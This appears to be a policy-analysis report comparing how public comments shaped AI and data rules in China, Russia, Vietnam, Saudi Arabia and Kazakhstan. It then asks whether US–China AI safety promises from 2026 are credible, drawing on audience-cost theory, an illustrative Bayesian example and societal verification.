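Among groups that submitted comments, domestic technology companies have the best record. They got their practices into the E-Commerce Law, and the CAC met most of their known complaints about its draft rules on generative AI. Investors in games companies did even better without submitting comments. Foreign companies failed to change the principles of the Cybersecurity Law, but their trade group reports some success on technical points in 2026.

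Scholars have a mixed record in changing draft rules. The difference seems to lie in what they asked for and which ministries were involved, not in their expertise. In 2023 seven scholars asked the CAC to narrow a security assessment, and the final rule narrowed it. They had proposed a better way to do what officials wanted, and they had allies in the ministries that promote industry. In 2024 law professors at two of China's most prestigious universities questioned whether the state should run an online identity system at all. The police ministry was in charge of the system, and censors removed the professors' arguments or platforms suspended their accounts.

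Ordinary users have gained the least from changes between drafts and final rules. No user group appears among the known critics of the generative AI draft, and the CAC dropped protections for users along with burdens on companies. Widespread public criticism of the network identity scheme produced, at most, a stronger promise that it would stay voluntary.

Most of the changes that match known objections also lighten companies' duties. Where the final texts became stricter, the new clauses served the state's own interests, such as blocking foreign services or protecting the national image. There are few precedents here for using a comment period to get the CAC to impose a tougher safety test on AI developers, and someone who wanted one would probably do better to persuade a ministry first.

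## Technology rules in Vietnam, Russia, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia

Vietnam, Russia, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia have also recently written national rules on AI or personal data. Russia's AI law developed much like China's rule on generative AI, with concessions to companies and fewer protections for users. There is too little evidence from the other three countries to test this pattern, because outsiders can rarely match what people asked for with what changed in the rules.

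### Russia's AI law

Russian ministries post draft laws and regulations on the Federal Portal of Draft Normative Legal Acts. The Ministry of Digital Development posted a draft AI law there on 18 March 2026 and took comments until 15 April (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Digital Development closes consultation on draft Law on Fundamentals*). The draft covered the development, implementation and use of AI and imposed duties on developers, service owners and users (Soloviova, 2026, *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation*).

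By late June the government had rewritten the bill, cutting it from 21 articles to 13 and replacing regulation with "support" for AI in its title. The State Duma passed the new version on 8 July. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported the president's signature on 27 July.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Law, July 2026 | Known critics of the draft |
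|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general | Models with at least 1 billion parameters | Unclear |
| Training data and staff for state-backed models | Russian data and Russian citizens only | No such rule | Large companies and trade associations |
| Foreign AI | Ban on cross-border AI | No general ban, but the government may reserve some uses for Russian models | Unclear, though the ban had caused public alarm |
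| Copyright in AI-generated works | Included | Dropped | The president's council on civil law |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Compulsory | Optional | Unclear |

The change that most closely matches a request concerns the training of "sovereign" and "national" models, which qualify for state support. According to the Russian technology news site SecurityLab (2026), companies that objected to the Russian-only rule included the oil company Rosneft, the electricity grid operator Rosseti, the mobile operator MegaFon and the online retailer Wildberries & Russ. These companies and several trade associations warned that the rule would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20 to 40 per cent and halve the speed at which products reached the market. They pointed out that all Russian developers use foreign components and open datasets, and that there is not enough openly available text in Russian.

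The companies had a strong case. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that almost all of Russia's major AI systems are based on foreign models, so the draft would probably have disqualified most of the products it was meant to promote. The final law lets developers of national models build on foreign components with open-source licences, but sovereign models must still be Russian at every stage of development.

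It is less clear how the companies made their case. *Inside Russia's "Sovereign AI" Plan* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, cites a Moscow Times report on Rosneft's response to the draft, dated two days after comments closed. Rosneft's head, Igor Sechin, is a close ally of Vladimir Putin and has little need for a public portal to reach the government. The state also controls both Rosneft and Rosseti, so the retreat partly resembles the changes to earlier Russian bills that Noble traced to disputes inside the executive.

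The law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead attributes the rewrite to criticism by the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which advises the president. The council had complained that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. That would explain why the clauses on copyright in AI-generated works disappeared, and perhaps those on liability. It does not explain why the government dropped the ban on cross-border AI, which mattered more to businesses than to experts on the Civil Code.

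The retreat on foreign AI is also only partial, because the government can still decide where organisations must use sovereign or national models. CNews (2026) expects the government to start with public administration, critical infrastructure and state information systems. Organisations in sensitive fields that already use foreign systems can keep them until 2032 if the data stay in Russia.

The March draft also had a category of "trusted" models and a register for them, both of which the government removed. Officials told the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, in an article that ComNews (2026) republished, that a trusted model is essentially one secure enough for critical infrastructure. If so, the security agencies lost little from the change, because the security service, the FSB, and the technical security regulator, FSTEC, already set requirements for software used there. Sovereign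 and national models must also conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", much like the "core socialist values" in China's generative AI rule.

Ordinary users lost more. Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* records that the ministry removed provisions on user rights that would have bound sellers of goods and services. Compulsory labelling of AI-generated content was also dropped. Under the final law, large online platforms must let users label audio or video made with a large model, but users don't have to label it, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

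The rewrite seems to have put copyright holders at a disadvantage after the comment period ended. The law allows developers to train sovereign and national models on copyrighted works that they obtained lawfully or that anyone can freely access. Denuo expects this use to be free. It also describes special treatment for model training as part of the shift away from the original draft, so the public probably never had a chance to comment on the exemption. In early July, rights holders warned the authorities that it would favour technology giants, Vedomosti (2026) reported. Artists, record labels and book publishers asked for payment, according to Business FM (2026). The Duma passed the law a day or two later without providing for any.

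Some technology executives also objected. Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the cybersecurity group InfoWatch, told Business FM that the law had gone from submission to adoption in a week, which she called unprecedented for the IT industry, and that it ignored experts' opinions. Digital Policy Alert lists the bill as under deliberation from 25 June, which makes it nearer two weeks, but her complaint still stands. Critics had only days to respond to the bill, which replaced a draft that the ministry had opened to public discussion for four weeks and then largely abandoned.

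The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, called the law a framework that the government would fill in with subordinate rules, and said the Duma must return to its main provisions by the end of 2026 (State Duma, 2026). Companies that persuaded the government to delete a clause from the bill may therefore have to argue the same point again when the government drafts a decree.

Some Russian institutions do report the input they receive. The Bank of Russia's *AI in finance* (2026) summarises responses to the bank's own discussion paper. Financial firms wanted accessible infrastructure, good training data, trust in the technology and favourable regulation, and the bank concluded that regulation should be "soft". The discussion paper was not a draft rule, so there are no draft and final versions to compare.

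### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam wrote its AI law quickly. The government gave the job to the Ministry of Science and Technology in late August 2025, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The ministry published a draft in September and accepted comments until 20 October. DFDL's *Vietnam* notes that the National Assembly session due to pass the law opened the same day. Amendments were still possible during the session, but the ministry had little time to rethink the draft before deputies received it.

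Business had a more formal role than in the CAC's consultations, because the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI) helped to organise the consultation as well as speaking for its members. On 15 October, it held a workshop on the draft with the ministry and the Assembly's committee on science, technology and environment, VietnamPlus reported. Scholars, lawyers and journalists attended as well as companies.

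The chamber's deputy secretary general, Dau Anh Tuan, warned there that "legal rigidity will stifle creativity" (Song Hà, 2025, *Vietnam's AI law*). But he did not oppose the law, and by the chamber's own account (VCCI, 2025) he praised the draft for approaching international standards on managing risk, labelling AI-generated content and testing products under supervision, even though the ministry had written it quickly.

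The timetable is the only part of the law whose draft and final versions can be compared with some confidence.

| | Draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 March 2026 |
| Delayed provisions | Prohibited acts and supervised testing after 12 months; duties for high-risk systems after 18 months | Most existing systems have until 1 March 2027 |
| Special treatment by sector | None in the timetable | Existing systems in health, education and finance have until 1 September 2027 |

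The dates come from two notes by the same law firm, Baker McKenzie (2025) on the draft and Baker McKenzie (2026) on the law. The draft would have delayed every duty for high-risk systems until July 2027, while the final law's grace periods cover systems already in operation. An existing high-risk system outside the three sectors that got a longer period has four months less to comply than under the draft, and developers of new systems may have lost the delay. The government seems to have redesigned the transition rather than simply made a concession to business, and it is unclear who asked for the change. Hospitals, schools and banks had an obvious interest in the longer period, but so did the ministries that supervise them.

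Many Assembly deputies had also asked for clearer provisions on a state AI fund, a national AI committee, the protection of vulnerable groups and the effects on employment, Nam Anh reported on 9 December in *The draft Artificial Intelligence Law is to be adjusted* (2025). The Assembly passed the law the next day, with 429 of 434 deputies in favour (Viet Nam News, *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence*, 2025). Any of these requests that succeeded must have reached the drafters well before the vote. Baker McKenzie found many vague points in the law that the government would have to clarify, which leaves room for later lobbying.

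### Saudi Arabia's data protection law

Saudi Arabia has a single website for public consultation, Istitlaa, which belongs to the National Competitiveness Center. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) uses it routinely, even for minor documents such as guidelines on licensing auditors of personal data processing (Riyadh Daily, *SDAIA Invites Public Feedback on Draft Guidelines*).

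The most useful case is Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, because the government delayed and amended it after issuing it. The government issued the law by royal decree in September 2021, and it was due to take effect on 23 March 2022. The day before, SDAIA postponed full enforcement for about a year, according to the law firm Akin Gump. In November 2022, SDAIA published amendments and took comments on them through Istitlaa for a month. Saudi Gazette's *SDAIA calls citizens to share feedback on amended personal data protection law* (2022) reported that SDAIA renewed the invitation ten days before the deadline. Digital Policy Alert records that the Council of Ministers adopted amendments on 21 March 2023.

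The draft amendments would have relaxed the original law's restrictions on sending personal data abroad and changed its provisions on "legitimate interests", a legal ground for processing data without consent. A specialist at Pinsent Masons thought the changes would help international businesses. Baker McKenzie saw them as an attempt to bring the law closer to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

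These concessions were already in the text when the consultation opened, so comments on the amendments cannot have produced them. Foreign companies may have complained earlier through other channels, but SDAIA was also still drafting the detailed regulations when it postponed enforcement and may not have been ready. It is unclear who commented in late 2022 or whether the amendments changed as a result. SDAIA has continued to consult since then. In April 2025 it opened a third consultation on the law's implementing regulations, mainly to clarify their procedures, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia Personal Data Protection Law* (2025).

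### Kazakhstan's AI law

Kazakhstan's government posts draft laws for comment on a portal called Open Legal Acts, but its AI law seems to have started in Parliament, which announced the bill in early 2025, according to Chambers. There is no reliable evidence that public comments changed the law.

The lower house approved the bill at first reading in May, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed it on 17 November. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Enacts AI Law, Parliament Weighs Opportunities and Risks* mentions amendments on culture, education, family and state control at the second reading in September. These may have been in a companion bill that changed other laws, so they are weak evidence that the main text changed at all.

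### Why the four states might differ

Roughly one rule from each state is too few to separate the effect of a country's political system from the effects of the rule's subject and timing.

Saudi Arabia and Russia depend on foreigners in different ways. Saudi Arabia's amendments to its data law suited international companies, which is consistent with the government wanting their investment. Few Western investors remain in Russia, but its developers rely on foreign open-source models. This reliance did more to undermine the draft AI law than any foreign company could have. Russian companies made an argument that foreign suppliers might have made for themselves in a more open economy.

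A strong business association gets access to officials. In Vietnam, the chamber sat beside those responsible for the law, but none of the known changes can be traced to the chamber. In Russia, trade associations objected alongside some of the country's largest companies, so it is hard to say whether the associations had any effect of their own.

In both Vietnam and Russia, commenters had little say over the government's goals, so the difference between party rule and personal rule is less informative than one might expect. Vietnam's Communist Party had made science and technology a priority in its Resolution 57, and Vietnam Law Magazine presents the AI law as a way of carrying out that policy. As with China's early AI rules, the Party set its priorities first and commenters could mainly discuss the means. In Russia, where power centres on the president, the government abandoned most of a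 published draft within about three months but kept the goal of promoting domestic models, which was never really open to comment.

Copying foreign laws makes it harder to tell whether public input influenced a rule. Vietnam and Kazakhstan both borrowed from the EU's AI Act, and Saudi Arabia's amendments moved towards the GDPR. When a company asks for something that European law already contains, a government following Europe may grant it without being persuaded. Copying also gives critics a respectable standard to cite. In Legal 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"*, the law firm GRATA International faulted the Kazakh draft because, unlike the EU's law, it did not separate personal from professional use of AI. A domestic firm can make that criticism without questioning the government's aims, and officials can accept it without admitting they gave in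 to pressure.

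## Whether their AI safety promises can be believed

A government can punish its own companies for breaking a rule, but no higher authority can enforce a promise between two governments. China made several such promises about AI to the United States in 2026, and they are the clearest case for judging whether a non-democratic state's AI safety promises can be believed. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

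### What China and the United States agreed

The May summit set up a trade council, which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes as choosing goods for tariff cuts. The AI agreements date from September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue that month, during a round of trade talks in the United States. It was the first only within the trade talks, since officials from Joe Biden's administration had discussed AI risk with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. Neither side announced a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

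During Xi's state visit later that month, the governments agreed to make the dialogue a standing one and to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Each published its own text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the White House also said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese text says "AI". These differences are small, but if the governments did not use the same name for the technology, they had probably not agreed on what counts as an incident.

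Xi said at the summit that AI should always be "under human control". China's account of the talks added that China and the US could jointly prevent its misuse (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, noted that the leaders reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026). An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), reported "no major breakthroughs" but also a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

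On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still left out who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert.

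Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers more than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement in Lima, which concerned only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But an officer who approves a computer-generated target list in a few seconds is also "involved", so the wording may rule out very little.

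The September agreement set only one date, for a dialogue in November, and it is unclear whether that dialogue took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, which may be all that Bessent meant when he predicted that their meeting would advance the dialogue. But Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary that Caixin published five days after they met, still described the next round as set for November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate round since then, or any result from one. Officials may have met quietly, or the round may have been delayed until closer to the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet again.

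China also makes AI promises to larger groups of countries. It hosted the 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific economies. According to *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says* (Stan, 2026), the Chinese official who chaired the preparatory meetings announced an "important consensus" on AI but did not explain what members had agreed. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit in South Korea. Chinese officials presented it as a body for coordinating rules and helping developing countries get access to AI. The proposal placed no limits on what Chinese developers could build.

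### What binds anyone

| Promise | Public terms | How outsiders could spot a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (China and US, September) | Next round in or by November | The date passes with no meeting |
| Channel for AI incidents (China and US, September) | No definition of an incident, no deadline for reporting one | They could not, without a definition |
| "Minimum guardrails" (China and US, November) | None | They could not |
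| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI (China and US, November) | Bessent's summary | Only through leaks or captured equipment |
| APEC consensus on safe AI use | No details from the chair | They could not |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A Chinese proposal for an international body | None, because it set no limits on China's developers |

None of the promises between China and the United States is a treaty, and no public text sets a penalty for breaking them. The dialogue has a date, but it commits the two sides only to talking.

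*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the incident channel could not remain a verbal promise. It called for the two governments to agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what would happen if one of them failed to report. It also cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that the September talks had been short of time and had left specifics for November. Such an account would be unlikely to publish these demands if Beijing strongly opposed them, but the commentary is weaker evidence of Beijing's position than an official proposal would be.

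States also make vague promises outside AI. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks in a declaration that set no timetable. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### What makes a promise credible

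A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe because breaking it would be difficult or would harm the promiser. Even a ruler who is willing to cheat can make one if the consequences of cheating would be bad enough.

Suppose G is what a ruler would gain by breaking a promise. The ruler keeps the promise if

G < H + F + V

where H is the punishment the ruler would suffer at home, F is the cost that other states would impose, and V is the value of the arrangement itself, which would end with the breach.

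For an incident channel, G is usually small, because a government gains little by letting a rival mistake a runaway model for an attack. V is positive as long as each side expects useful warnings from the other. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts could make the relationship more durable, which would mean that V grows with use. But G may suddenly become large if an incident would embarrass the government or expose a military project.

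A limit on how powerful a model may be is much harder to sustain, because G could include an economic and military lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to act aggressively together. Trump had told reporters that same month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." The United States also tightened its restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Those restrictions also affect credibility, because a government that already faces penalties has less to lose by misbehaving, unless the other side offers to lift some of the penalties in return for compliance.

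Arguments about non-democratic states usually concentrate on H, the punishment at home.

### Audience costs with and without elections

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for publicly going back on a commitment. James Fearon gave the idea its standard form in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, two states dispute a prize, and at each moment each can attack, back down or let the crisis continue. A leader who backs down loses face at home, and loses more the longer the crisis has lasted. A bluffing leader risks little by making an early threat, but will not want to stay in a crisis that makes retreat steadily more damaging. The other side can therefore treat a leader's staying in the crisis as some evidence that the leader is not bluffing.

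Fearon concluded that the state with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and suggested that democracies would usually have the stronger audience because voters can remove a leader. Democracies would then be more credible. If nothing else affected credibility, a Chinese or Russian promise would be less believable than an American one.

Jessica Weeks disputed the link to democracy in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). Most dictators depend on a group of powerful people, such as party leaders or generals, who can also remove them. Soviet leaders ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, for example, and his climbdown over missiles in Cuba was among their grievances. Weeks argued that audience costs require that the people who could punish a leader can act together and disapprove of backing down, and that foreigners can see that punishment is possible. She tested this by examining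 how often the target of a military threat fought back, reasoning that a target resists less when it believes the threat. Democracies had no significant advantage over most kinds of autocracy. The exceptions included regimes built around one person, where elites cannot easily act together against the leader.

China has changed since the period Weeks studied, which ended in 1999. It held orderly handovers of the Party leadership in 2002 and 2012, but in 2018 it removed the limit on presidential terms, and it has concentrated power in Xi. Scholars disagree about how far China has become a personal regime. On Weeks's theory, the further it has moved in that direction, the less believable its promises are. The theory gives even less reason to believe promises from Russia, where power centres on Putin.

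Ordinary citizens may also affect whether a government's promises can be believed. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. As audience-cost theory predicts, respondents disapproved more of a government that did nothing if it had first explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague, tough talk even when no action followed. Chinese leaders could also reduce disapproval of inaction by explaining that China would succeed later.

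The difference between explicit and vague statements matters for AI. If the pattern carries over, Chinese citizens might punish a leader for breaking a precise promise, but "minimum guardrails" is too vague for anyone to be caught breaking. American leaders benefit from vagueness too. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that leaders generally avoid statements that would limit their options, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches earlier words.

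A larger difficulty is that these studies are about threats, while an AI safety commitment is a promise of restraint. Weiss and Dafoe's respondents were judging how firmly their government stood up to foreigners. A Chinese leader who dropped a limit on AI that Washington also wanted might look strong to the same people, and so gain from breaking the promise. Audience costs could then work against AI safety in China, and nationalist voters could have the same effect in the United States. No experiment seems to have tested this with the Chinese public.

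### The argument that consultation makes promises believable

Someone who takes a hopeful view of consultation could argue as follows:

1. Consultation gives companies, experts and citizens a stake in a policy, because they helped to shape it.
2. People with a stake will resist if the government reverses the policy, and their resistance makes reversal costly.
3. Foreign governments can see that reversal would be costly.
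4. Therefore, foreign governments can believe an AI safety promise from a state that consults.

Consultation may give companies a stake in the rules they comment on. For *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* (2019), Edmund Malesky and Markus Taussig invited randomly chosen Vietnamese firms to comment on a draft workplace-safety rule and found that these firms later complied better. In China, the companies that objected to the draft measures on generative AI have an interest in keeping the looser text they received.

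But that is an interest in looser regulation, and Russian companies gained the same kind of interest when they won concessions on their country's AI law. In both countries, the people who gained a stake through consultation would mostly welcome their government abandoning a strict safety limit. They might more strongly defend a commitment that suits large companies, such as a costly licence that keeps out smaller rivals.

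Having a stake in a policy does not always make it possible to resist. Investors in Chinese games companies forced a retreat within days because the share price fell publicly. Law professors who criticised the national network identity scheme had no such way to apply pressure, and platforms suspended their accounts. They were opposing a new policy rather than the reversal of an old one, but a scientist who complained that China had abandoned an AI safety promise would be closer to their position than to the investors'. The crowd that objected to the Public Security law is a more hopeful precedent, since the legislature changed the text. But those people were defending their own freedom to dress and speak as they liked, and few would feel as directly affected by the terms of an incident channel.

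The weakest claim in the argument is that foreigners can see the punishment leaders would face for breaking a promise. Because the CAC keeps both the comments and its meetings private, a foreign official cannot tell whether a Chinese AI rule has many powerful defenders or none. On Weeks's account, even a real punishment does not make a promise more credible if outsiders cannot see it.

The argument also holds only if people were consulted on the same policy the state promised abroad. Leaders made the September commitments at a summit, and economic officials handled the talks before it. The public comments on China's AI rules were about training data, labels and security assessments, and commenting on those subjects gave people no stake in a hotline.

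A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. Chinese ministries that co-sign a rule have a recognised say in it, can obstruct rival agencies that try to change it, and gain work and authority by enforcing it. If several of them took on defined duties under an international AI agreement, they might resist its abandonment to protect their own roles. This prediction is based on how Chinese agencies behave in domestic disputes, and the 2026 promises are too limited to test it. Public consultation would contribute little to this resistance, because the agencies would have the same interest even if no citizen had ever sent a comment.

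### The argument that the promises are empty

The opposite view is just as easy to set out:

1. Only elections or independent courts can make it costly for a government to break a promise.
2. Non-democratic states have neither.
3. A promise that costs nothing to break is empty.
4. Therefore, AI safety promises by non-democratic states are empty.

By definition, these states lack elections that could remove their rulers, and China's courts do not hear challenges to regulations from the public. But other groups can still penalise rulers. Weeks found that party elites can do so, and Weiss and Dafoe found that Chinese citizens penalise at least some broken threats. Investors in games companies imposed a cost before any court or voter could have acted.

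Other states can also put pressure on a government. In September 2015, also on a state visit to Washington, Xi agreed with Barack Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for the benefit of its companies. The Obama administration had been preparing sanctions. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen steeply, starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. By December 2018, American prosecutors were accusing China of breaking the promise.

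The episode partly supports both sides. There would have been little point in preparing sanctions to obtain a worthless promise. But the reduction in hacking began before the promise, so it cannot be an effect of it, and Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military at about the same time may explain part of the fall. The accusations of renewed hacking did have consequences for China, since the United States cited cyber intrusions and the theft of trade secrets among its grounds for its 2018 tariffs on Chinese goods.

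A promise can also be believable when there is no penalty for breaking it. Drivers keep to one side of the road mainly because that is safest when everyone else does. An agreement to share warnings about AI incidents may work similarly, as long as both governments want to know about incidents. Such a promise can be believable even from a ruler who has nothing to fear at home, but the same reasoning does not apply to promises the ruler would be better off breaking.

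Arms control shows that a state can make a credible promise without voters or judges to enforce it. The Soviet Union was a one-party state when it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, and it destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty while American inspectors watched. The reassurance this gave the West had limits, however. The United States later accused Russia of developing a missile that the treaty banned, and withdrew in 2019.

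### Democracies break promises too

If elections and independent courts made promises safe, democracies would seldom reverse themselves. The United States provides several counterexamples, some of them about AI.

The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. The United States also left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 under Biden, and began to leave again in January 2025. Americans who had voted for the government that made these commitments could do little to stop the withdrawals. Elections can even cause such reversals, because a leader who campaigned against a promise faces no political penalty at home for breaking it.

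Courts offer less protection than the dismissive argument implies. When Jimmy Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the president could act alone, so the independence of American judges did not make the promise harder to break.

American AI policy has also changed between administrations. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. In November 2023, the United States, Britain, China and Saudi Arabia signed a declaration on AI risk at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the joint statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

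Since then, Trump has given little sign of wanting firmer commitments. According to The Straits Times, he was reluctant in September 2026 to add guardrails that might weaken the American lead. In Shenzhen he promised not to allow strong regulation of superintelligence. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's. Chinese officials therefore have their own reasons to wonder whether the United States would keep a promise on AI if the mood changed.

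Democracies and non-democratic states are still not equally trustworthy. An American reversal is usually public, and journalists, legislators and former officials can argue about it openly. When the United States left the Iran agreement, the news was public within minutes. A Chinese or Russian government that quietly stopped keeping an AI promise could hide it for much longer, because the people who might reveal it would run serious risks. The two kinds of state may therefore differ much less in how often they break promises than in how soon others find out.

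### What a consultation should do to a foreign government's beliefs

Outsiders cannot observe whether a state is sincere, but they can ask how much more often a sincere state would take a given action than an insincere one. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The numbers in this example are invented and do not estimate the behaviour of China or any other state.

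Suppose a foreign government initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that another state means to keep its AI safety promise. Also suppose that sincere states consult the public on their AI rules 95 per cent of the time, and insincere states 90 per cent. Sincere states accept international inspections 60 per cent of the time, and insincere states 10 per cent.

Imagine 200 states, of which 100 are sincere and 100 are not. Then 95 of the sincere states and 90 of the insincere ones consult, making 185 in all. The chance that a state which consults is sincere is therefore

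95 ÷ (95 + 90) = 0.51

Only 70 states accept inspections, 60 of them sincere and 10 insincere, so the chance that a state which accepts them is sincere is

60 ÷ (60 + 10) = 0.86

| What the foreign government sees | Sincere states that do this | Insincere states that do this | Belief that the state is sincere, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state consults | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| The state does not consult | 5% | 10% | 33% |
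| The state accepts inspections | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| The state refuses inspections | 40% | 90% | 31% |

In the example, consultation raises the estimated probability that a state is sincere by about one percentage point, because insincere states find consulting nearly as easy as sincere ones do. Accepting inspections raises it by 36 points, because insincere states have a strong reason to refuse. The increase depends on the ratio between the rates at which sincere and insincere states take each step, which is about 1.06 for consultation and 6 for inspections. Failing to consult is stronger evidence than consulting, but almost every state consults.

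The starting belief also matters. A sceptical government that began at 10 per cent confidence would move to 10.5 per cent after seeing a consultation and to 40 per cent after seeing the state accept inspections. Even then, it would be less confident than the first government was before seeing any evidence.

The CAC consults as a matter of routine, and did so on both the lenient generative AI rules and the network identity scheme. Once a foreign government knows about this habit, the next draft adds almost nothing to what it knows. Ten consultations would raise its belief in the safety promises from 50 to 63 per cent if they were independent of one another, but because they follow from the same habit, the increase is smaller.

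The invented inspection figures depend on how good the inspections are. If inspections were easy to evade, insincere states might accept them 40 per cent of the time instead of 10, and acceptance would raise the belief that a state is sincere to only 60 per cent. Any state, democratic or not, can appear open by agreeing to checks that it expects to pass whatever it does.

Consultation would be better evidence of sincerity if the CAC proposed a demanding safety test for AI developers, published the companies' objections, explained why it disagreed and then kept the test. A government that did not mean to enforce the test would have less reason to anger the companies over it. So far, the known changes to China's AI drafts have mostly favoured the companies.

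The incident channel of September 2026 resembles the consultation row of the table more than the inspection row. A government that planned to conceal its worst accidents could have agreed to the channel as easily as one that planned to report them, because the agreement did not define an incident or set a deadline for alerts. A government with something to hide would find it harder to accept a list of reportable incidents, a time limit and a consequence for failing to report. Abiri's commentary goes further and suggests that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Officials in Beijing can apply the same reasoning to Washington, which has agreed to nothing more specific.

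## Checking compliance where society cannot speak freely

Other parties can verify that a state is keeping a commitment by, for example, sending inspectors to count missiles or photographing a shipyard by satellite. Societal verification relies on people inside the state, such as employees, scientists, journalists and other citizens, to report violations. The physicist Joseph Rotblat argued for it in the early 1990s as a supplement to inspections in a world without nuclear weapons, because no inspectorate could be sure of finding every warhead. A state can publish all its draft rules and still leave outsiders without societal verification.

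### From a published rule to a data centre

Suppose China promised other states that no company would train a very large AI model without testing it for dangerous abilities, and the CAC then published a draft rule to that effect, took comments and issued a final text. A foreign government could use this record to check that China had turned the promise into a legal duty, and to see who had to run the tests and who could punish a failure to do so. It could compare the two texts to see which clauses had come under pressure. If some companies published their objections, as Chinese firms did over the generative AI draft, it would also learn who found the tests expensive and so had most reason to skip them. Objections can disclose other useful facts too, such as the Russian developers' dependence on foreign components.

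The record of a public consultation is complete before the rule takes effect. A laboratory decides later whether to run the required tests, whether to report the results honestly, and whether to train a second model at an undeclared site. No commenter has a reason to disclose plans to break the rule, so outsiders need other evidence to establish that companies run the tests the law requires. This is equally true in the United States, where the public record of a consultation is much fuller.

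Published test results would be one such kind of evidence, but there are few. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and for only nine had the developer published the results by launch. The companies may have tested many more models privately. The count covers only Chinese firms, so it does not show whether they publish less than American ones.

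### People who could report a violation

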